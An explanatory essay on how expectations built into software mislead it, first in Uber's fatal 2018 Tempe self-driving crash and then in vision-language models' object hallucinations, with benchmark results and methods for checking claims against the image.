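A self-driving car can do harm by braking for a false alarm or by failing to brake when it should. The cars Uber tested on public roads in 2018 delayed hard braking so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. On the evening of 18 March, one of them, a modified Volvo SUV, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first recorded pedestrian death involving a self-driving car.

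The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Several things went wrong. Besides the braking delay, the software predicted where objects would go using background knowledge that made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

### How the class set the expected path

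The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and its software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted possible paths from two sources. One was the object's *tracking history*, the places where the sensors had previously located it. The other was a typical *goal* for its class, which acted as an informed prior on its movement. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes these goals:

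| Class | Goal |
|---|---|
| Vehicle in a traffic lane | Travel along the lane |
| Bicycle in a traffic lane | Travel along the lane |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | None, but the software could predict a path from the person's measured velocity if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian |
| Other | None, and the software treated the object as stationary |

Whenever the class changed, the software treated the object as new and ignored its tracking history. The object's earlier positions were measurements, so they remained useful even if the label was wrong. Ignoring them would make sense if a new class meant that the sensors had found a different object.

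### The last 5.6 seconds

The SUV was in the right-hand through lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h), and Herzberg was walking towards that lane from the left. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the SUV |
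| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, on a collision course |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg on the right. That would have been reasonable for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the plan no longer worked.

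The lane widths in the NTSB's report give a rough estimate of Herzberg's path. She was about 3 metres from the median when the radar first detected her, and about 6 metres from it 1.7 seconds later, when she entered the left through lane, so she was walking briskly, at about 1.8 metres per second. In the 3.9 seconds left before impact, continuing in a straight line at that speed would have taken her to about 13 metres from the median, within the SUV's lane, which extended from roughly 10 to 14 metres. If the software had kept her earlier positions and measured them accurately, it could have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead by extending her path.

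Lost history may not explain the whole failure. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as a bicycle without interruption, so it could build up a new history. At that walking speed she moved nearly two metres sideways, yet the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The prediction depended on more factors than the NTSB lists, but the goal seems to have outweighed the observed movement.

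An example with invented numbers shows the two problems separately. Suppose the software initially gives a 1% probability that an object in a lane is crossing it, and each new position is three times as likely if the object is crossing as if it is following the lane. If the measurements are independent, five of them raise the probability of crossing to 71%. If the software changes the object's class after every second measurement and discards its history each time, the probability never gets above about 8%. If crossing is not among the possible goals, its prior is zero, and no number of measurements can raise it. Uber's software may not have calculated probabilities this way, but it had both weaknesses.

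The NTSB writes that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. This is hard to reconcile with its description of the software, in which crosswalks affected a pedestrian's goal, not the classification. Elsewhere it attributes the failure to the general difficulty of identifying objects. If that is right, the rule for pedestrians away from a crosswalk never applied to her. The goals for vehicles and bicycles did apply, and they ruled out crossing even more firmly. A steady "pedestrian" label might have helped, because away from a crosswalk it came with no goal, and the system would have predicted her path from her measured movement.

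### The delay before braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, which gave it time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but it did not alert her when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because of concerns about false alarms.

The software also could not brake harder than 7 m/s², about three-quarters of the SUV's maximum on that road, or increase its braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to soften the impact. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, as it did 0.2 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

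Removing the delay alone would probably not have reduced the impact speed much. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have hit at 30 to 35 mph if braking had begun 1.2 seconds before impact and built up at the permitted rate, and at below 20 mph if the full 7 m/s² had been available immediately. Each of these limits mattered because the late prediction left so little time to brake.

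The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, with a separate camera and radar. This system could have served as an independent check on Uber's software, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two radars used the same frequencies and there was no way to prioritise conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the SUV was travelling at about the highest speed for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function (43 mph). But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, and the standard car either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

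### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, rather than any of these design decisions. She was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and did not look up until one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start a response that prevented the crash.

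The NTSB also listed contributing factors. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risks, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Other factors the NTSB named were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

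The prediction software comes under the first of these factors. The NTSB expects an experimental system to make mistakes, but it criticised Uber for failing to manage the risk from mistakes the company should have anticipated. According to *What's my role?* (2024), which analyses responsibility for the crash, prosecutors concluded in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court.

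### Rules of conduct as predictions

"People should cross at crosswalks" is a *norm*, a rule about how people ought to behave, but a path predictor needs to know how they do behave. The two are easy to confuse because most people follow most traffic rules, which often makes a norm a fairly good prediction. A norm still holds when someone breaks it, whereas a single counterexample disproves a claim that something cannot happen. ROAD-R therefore leaves the crossing rule out of its hard constraints.

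Arizona law requires pedestrians outside a crosswalk to give way to vehicles. That rule settles who has the right of way, but it does not indicate how likely somebody is to be in the road. The law also requires drivers to take care to avoid hitting "any pedestrian on any roadway", a provision that would be largely unnecessary if everyone obeyed the first.

Uber had plenty of evidence that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber had trained the operators for these encounters with motorised dummies on a closed course, yet its software did not treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian's possible goal. At the crash site, four signs on the median prohibited crossing, which suggests that somebody expected people to cross there, and a decorative brick pattern on the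 median looked like a path. The city has since replaced the bricks with rocks.

The NTSB concluded that pedestrians crossing away from intersections "should be an anticipated safety risk" for tests in cities. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added that more than 70% of pedestrian deaths in the United States occur between intersections and away from crosswalks. The assumption therefore excluded the situations in which most pedestrians die, though such crossings may be less common and more dangerous than others.

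A norm can still be useful as a soft rule if its weight comes from observed behaviour. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) takes this approach, using traffic recordings to estimate how pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles can be expected to behave. It follows a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, which says developers should consider the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. *Risk Management Core* (2023) proposes explicitly including irregular crossing in an automated car's specification, and using the traffic situation as well as a person's distance from a crosswalk to infer whether they intend to cross.

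Even a 5% chance that someone will step into the lane can justify slowing down, but a planner that receives only the most likely path cannot take that chance into account.

Still, a car cannot prepare for everything. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that limits how badly the car must expect others to behave, so that it is not too cautious to be useful. One rule is that right of way is "given, not taken", so the car must not rely on having it.

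Developers still have to judge what is foreseeable, and they can get it wrong. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an incident, using terms such as "insane hypothetical". Although the car was no longer tracking a pedestrian, it braked for the occupied space in front of it on the assumption that this could be a person. It braked hard only after the impact, but this default is safer than treating an unknown object as stationary.

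### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then, its software could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's tracking history when the object's class changed. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and let braking build up four times as fast. Volvo's safety systems stayed on during automated driving. Each car again had two operators, and a camera alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

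Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. It told the NTSB that this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before that time. That would have prevented the crash. But the new version also classified her correctly, so the simulation does not show how much the new goal or the retained history contributed. The test was also easier to pass because Uber's engineers already knew about this crash when they changed the software.

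Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. At that speed a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so the software can wait for better evidence before it brakes.

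## Common-sense expectations in vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from huge numbers of pictures with text. Besides learning to answer questions about a picture, it learns what pictures usually contain, such as sinks in kitchens, handlebars on bicycles and red strawberries. These expectations form an *implicit prior*, which shifts the model's answers much as an informed prior does, though nobody wrote it down. After the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers could add an entry to the list of pedestrian goals in their software, but a vision-language model has no such list. Its expectations are stored in the same weights that process the image.

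iNaturalist can leave out the Geomodel's score and recover what the image classifier alone would have answered. A vision-language model produces a single probability for each answer, given the picture and the question, with no separate factor to remove. Mahmud and colleagues describe a stage in between, from about 2019 to 2021, when many systems retrieved facts from an external store that developers could update without retraining the model.

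*Steering* comes closest to switching off a model's stored knowledge. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) shows a model an object in the wrong colour, such as a strawberry, and asks either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" The difference between the model's internal activations for the two questions gives a direction. Adding that direction while the model answers pushes it towards the picture or towards its stored knowledge. This adjusts a general tendency, but it doesn't reveal what the model expects or correct an individual wrong expectation.

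Another approach is to have the model write out its expectations. *Scout* (2026), a system for wildlife cameras, prompts a vision-language model to list the species likely to appear at a named location. This list replaces a range map, and someone who knows the site could correct it. Scout then trains a small classifier on iNaturalist photographs of the listed species. It adds a missing species only when the vision-language model identifies it in a picture, so a gap in that model's knowledge could affect both the original list and later additions.

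### Pictures that defy expectation

When a picture shows what people expect, a model can answer correctly without using the picture. Researchers therefore build pictures in which the expected answer is wrong. For example, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) gave 91 well-known animals an extra leg and asked models to count the legs.

Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, did this on a larger scale with a test called ContraSense. GPT-4.1 wrote descriptions of impossible or unusual scenes, with six multiple-choice questions for each, and an image generator drew the scenes. Five people checked the 18,000 candidates and kept 4,698 question-answer pairs. The scenes break expectations in five ways:

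| Violation | Example | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A wooden boat in a bathroom | 62.3% | 57.5% |
| Attribute | A black banana | 58.9% | 52.1% |
| Size | A cat towering over city buildings | 62.2% | 50.6% |
| Physics | A full glass of water floating in mid-air | 61.6% | 54.7% |
| Function or state | A burning ice cube | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| None (ordinary scenes) | | 86.1% | 92.0% |

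GPT-4.1 had the best overall score, 60.03%, compared with 96.04% for people. Each picture receives the score of its worst question, so a model that answered 92% of the questions correctly, with independent errors, would also score about 60%. But the models did even worse on a hand-picked set of questions whose answers are themselves unexpected. GPT-4.1 got 45% of these right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

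The gap between models' scores on ordinary and unusual scenes depends on more than how well they process images. When Lin and colleagues replaced the pictures with random noise, the models still answered, on average, more than 95% of the common-sense questions about ordinary scenes correctly. Scores on ordinary scenes therefore partly reflect questions that the models can answer from their implicit prior alone. The models also avoided the last of the five options, so the test's format caused some of their errors.

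ContraSense provides little evidence about current systems, because newer models have long replaced the closed models it tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash). *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly newer models on pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the ordinary pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. The researchers made the test harder by mentioning the usual fact before asking the question, so the models may do better with a neutral question.

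### Noticing a missing part

In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) used much newer models and real photographs. They removed one part that the pictured object cannot work without, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, to make 452 edited images, each paired with its original. The models received one image at a time and had to classify the named part as clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

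On the originals, all nine models were right at least 94% of the time. The table shows how often they recognised that the part was missing, first without help and then after a message that a detector had not found it:

| Model | Without help | After the detector message |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 60.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% | 61.5% |
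| Grok 4.7 | 50.0% | 63.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% | 62.6% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 46.2% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.7% | 59.7% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6% | 57.7% |

All nine models came out in 2026, and Luo and colleagues tested them in early October. The list does not include the largest companies' most capable models or anything released since, so the best current result may be higher. People recognised the missing part 97.6% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same people's answers to decide which images to edit again.

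Naming the part might have led the models to report it as visible. To test this, the researchers asked five of the models to list every visible part instead. When the researchers corrected for parts that the models also left out on the originals, the results differed from the first test by less than eight points, and the ranking stayed the same.

The researchers invented the detector message, but it was true, and they also asked the models to reconsider. Even so, 44–85% of errors remained, depending on the model. The researchers sent the message only for edited images, so the experiment can't show whether the models used the message as evidence or just went along with it. Sending a false message about an intact object would distinguish these two explanations.

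A plausibility check would not help here, because the wrong answer is the plausible one. Any reasonable knowledge base would include the fact that a bicycle has a handlebar.

Luo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to tell edited images from originals. They measured performance by *AUROC*, the probability that a random image of one kind scores higher than a random image of the other (0.5 is chance). The classifier reached 0.89–0.94, while the model's own immediate answer reached 0.82. When the model reasoned first, it recognised only 29% of the missing parts. The information may therefore be present in the network but be overridden by the expectation when the model answers. However, the classifier may instead have detected traces of the editing, since in a related test, regions far from the missing part indicated its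 absence just as well.

On a smaller set of images, steering this model at the strongest setting raised the share of missing parts it recognised from 28% to 65%, but also raised the share of intact parts it called missing from 3% to 22%.

### Objects with and without their scene

Expectations about scenes can also be useful. For example, a blurred object in a kitchen is probably a kettle. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much two open models rely on these expectations. They asked the models to identify 2,392 objects from photographs of eight types of scene, showing each object once in the full photograph and once on a plain grey background.

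InternVL3.5-14B identified 91% of objects shown in their scenes and 76% of objects shown without them. LLaVA-1.5-13B identified 62% with the scene and 71% without it. Context improved one model's accuracy and reduced the other's, so whether it helps a given model has to be tested.

The design may exaggerate the benefit for InternVL. Each question offered the right object and seven others, one typical of each of the other scene types. A model that recognises a kitchen can often pick the kitchen object without examining it, and both models recognised at least 96% of the scenes. LLaVA did worse in the full scene despite this help. The test also did not place objects in unsuitable scenes, where ContextShift found that detectors miss objects most often.

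The models can also infer a scene from an object. Shown a single object on a grey background, LLaVA chose the right type of scene 59% of the time and InternVL 53%. Both scored about 85% if any scene in which the object sometimes occurs counts as correct. One object is evidently enough to suggest a plausible setting, which can then suggest other objects that are not there.

### Checking a claim with a detector

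When a model mentions an object that is not in the picture, researchers call it *object hallucination*. One remedy is to check each mention with an *open-vocabulary detector*, a separate model that searches an image for whatever a text names and returns boxes with scores. A single high score is weak evidence, because the wording of the search or a patch of background can cause it. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, therefore test whether several searches agree. Their method, SSAV, works as follows:

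1. It searches for the object with four phrases: "dog", "a photo of dog", "an image containing dog" and "dog in the scene".
2. It averages the best score from each search. This is the semantic score.
3. It links two searches if their best boxes have an IoU of at least 0.5, and finds the largest linked group. Let ρ be the group's share of the four searches and u the average IoU between its boxes.
4. For each search in the group, it compares the best box with the runner-up. If their scores have odds o₁ and o₂ (a score s has odds s / (1 − s)), the *dominance* is o₁ / (o₁ + o₂), which is 0.5 for a tie. Let d be the group's average.
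5. The spatial score is ρ × u × d, and the final score is √(semantic score × spatial score).

If the four searches for a real dog have an average score of 0.6 and all find the same place, and u and d are both 0.9, the spatial score is 0.81 and the final score is 0.70. For a handbag that isn't there, the average might be 0.3, with only two of the four searches agreeing and u and d both at 0.6. The spatial score is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the final score is 0.23.

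If the model is describing a picture, SSAV deletes objects whose final score is below a threshold. If it is answering a yes-or-no question, SSAV adjusts the model's preference for "yes":

new preference = old preference + λ × (final score − τ)

When λ is 3 and τ is 0.4, the handbag's score lowers the preference from 0.3 to about −0.2, so the answer becomes "no".

The usual test, POPE, asks whether particular objects are in a picture. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B depend on how the test chooses the absent objects:

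| Absent objects | LLaVA alone | With SSAV |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Common in the data | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| Often seen with the objects in the picture | 79.9% | 83.1% |

SSAV helps most where common-sense expectations are most misleading, and slightly worsens results where they aren't misleading. It reduced the share of written descriptions that mentioned at least one absent object from 49.4% to 32.8%. Deleting the same number of objects from the descriptions at random reduced it to 43.4%, so mentioning fewer objects would account for over a third of the improvement.

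SSAV also deletes real objects. In 500 descriptions it rejected 464 mentions, but at most 411 of all the mentions could have been hallucinations, so at least 53 of the deleted objects were real. The true number must be higher, because many hallucinations survived. SSAV is particularly weak on pictures with several objects of the same kind, because it can score "dog" lower when there are two dogs than when there is one. If two searches choose one dog and two choose an equally clear second dog, ρ and d both fall to about 0.5, and the final score in the first example drops from 0.70 to 0.37.

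The checks added 15.9% to the running time, which is modest for 6,276 detector searches. But the three models Ren and colleagues tested are old, and the weaker two gained about 12 to 13 points on the hardest POPE questions. A current model may gain less from the same detector.

### Asking the same model again

CLOSE (Wang and Lai, 2026) checks a model's image descriptions using only the model itself. When a description mentions a new object, CLOSE pauses the writing and asks the model, without showing it the description, "Is there a *X* in this image?" It combines the answer with signs of uncertainty in the model's internal activations to rank the mention's risk against that of earlier mentions. If the mention is among the riskiest 20%, for example, CLOSE goes back, bans the word and lets the model continue.

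For LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose original descriptions of 500 pictures mentioned 1,232 real objects, the results were:

| Share of mentions refused | Hallucinated objects | Real objects lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 0 |
| 20% | 183 | 50 |
| 40% | 35 | 276 |
| 50% | 19 | 412 |

The 20% setting is a good compromise, and it took 18% more time. Beyond that, the number of real objects lost rises quickly. At 20%, hallucinations also fell from 440 to 192 in the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, although many of the remaining ones were scoring mistakes, such as counting the colour orange as a fruit.

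Banning words can also shift errors to words that aren't banned. In one example, the model replaced the banned "bowl" with "bowel". On another set of pictures, a version of CLOSE that checked only the test's official list of objects removed every hallucination on that list, but hallucinated objects outside it rose from 153 to 210. Checking a much larger vocabulary cut the total number of hallucinated objects from 312 to 9, but also removed 24% of the real objects.

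A model can catch its own errors surprisingly well. At the 20% setting, CLOSE reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 50.0% to 29.2%, a slightly larger reduction than SSAV achieved with an external detector, though the two tests may not have used the same pictures. A likely reason is that a fresh question removes the influence of the text already written. In a description, each new word depends on the earlier words as well as the picture, so a model that has mentioned a kitchen and a refrigerator is more likely to add "microwave".

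The model rejected only 44–62% of its hallucinations when asked about them directly. It repeated the rest, often with as much confidence as for real objects. The internal activations revealed some of these repeated errors, but they come from the same network, so CLOSE has no outside evidence against an expectation that affects both the description and the second answer.

In *Not Blind but Silenced*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead alter the image. Their method, ACE, pastes something absurd into the background, such as a fire truck in an underwater scene, and compares the model's word probabilities with and without it. If the probabilities hardly change, they assume that expectation is driving the text, and ACE corrects the probabilities more strongly. With ACE, the share of LLaVA-1.5 descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 48.3% to 40.4%. The reasoning is somewhat shaky,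 because they also argue that hallucinations fluctuate under such changes while real objects stay stable.

### Language models as plausibility judges

A language model knows far more about everyday life than any handwritten list of rules, so it seems a natural judge of another system's output. Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026), in *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, tested one in a robot that searches its stored images for an object. They used 100 queries in each of eight apartments, and about 30% of the objects were not there. The system first selected five likely images by their captions. A language model that read the captions, a detector called SAM3, or both together then decided whether one of the images showed the object:

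| Judge | Absent objects rejected | Present objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with captions | 8.5% | 76.8% |
| SAM3 | 92.5% | 63.8% |
| Language model with captions and SAM3 scores | 77.5% | 78.3% |

The language model alone was almost useless as a check. It accepted 91.5% of the absent objects, so even if it had accepted every object that was present, its accepting an object would have raised the odds that the object was there by only 9%. Paul and colleagues had allowed it to infer objects that the captions did not mention. If a caption describes a sink and a bottle of cleaner, the model may infer that there is dish soap, which is a reasonable guess about any kitchen but provides no evidence about the one described.

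Allowing the language model to overrule SAM3 tripled the false acceptance rate, from 7.5% to 22.5%, but the system also found more of the objects that were there. At these rates, 800 queries would produce 81 more correct finds and 36 more false ones. Part of the gain probably came from understanding language rather than from knowledge of the world, because SAM3 struggles with descriptions such as "backpack by the couch". In a smaller test of 36 queries on a real robot, the language model found no additional objects and made the system worse at rejecting absent ones.

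A vision-language model that sees the picture can reject wrong descriptions much more reliably than a threshold on a detector's score. *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026) gave such a model the boxes that a detector had proposed for a description taken from a different picture. When the picture contained nothing of the described category, the model wrongly accepted 0.9% of the descriptions, while the threshold accepted 44.2%. When the picture did contain something of that category, the rates rose to 9.2% and 80.7%, though some of those descriptions fitted the picture. A separate trained verifier was more accurate overall on the harder cases, because it rejected fewer objects that were present.

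These results look far better than those for missing parts, where the newest models tested were wrong on 30–60% of the edited images. This may be because the pictures differ in how strongly they suggest the wrong answer. A picture does little to suggest a description taken from a random photograph, whereas a bicycle strongly suggests a handlebar. This is only a plausible reading, since the models and tasks differ. *Do MLLMs Have Human-Like Spatial Commonsense?* (2026) found a similar tendency when models had to judge from the visible scene whether a covered area hid a particular object. Overall, they were more prone to report absent objects than to miss hidden ones.

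A detector is not necessarily an independent check on the model either. *DASH* (2025) used OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, to check for hallucinations and found that the detector's errors clustered in certain categories. For example, it failed to recognise plush mice and coloured eggs. An unusual object can therefore make the detector and the model fail for the same reason, as with the traffic-sign detectors that shared the main model's weaknesses.

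Luo and colleagues measured this problem by testing detectors on original images and on versions edited to remove a part. OWLv2 reported the part in 85.8% of the originals, but also in 74.1% of the edited images. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds that the part is present by only 0.858 / 0.741, or about 1.16, which would raise a 50% probability to 54%. The other two detectors distinguished the images no better.

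Sun and colleagues found that showing models the ordinary and altered pictures together did not reliably stop them from giving the expected answer. Enlarging the relevant area helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, while several open models gained little or got worse. In an inspection, giving a model an older photograph of the same object for comparison may therefore not stop it from relying on what such objects usually look like.
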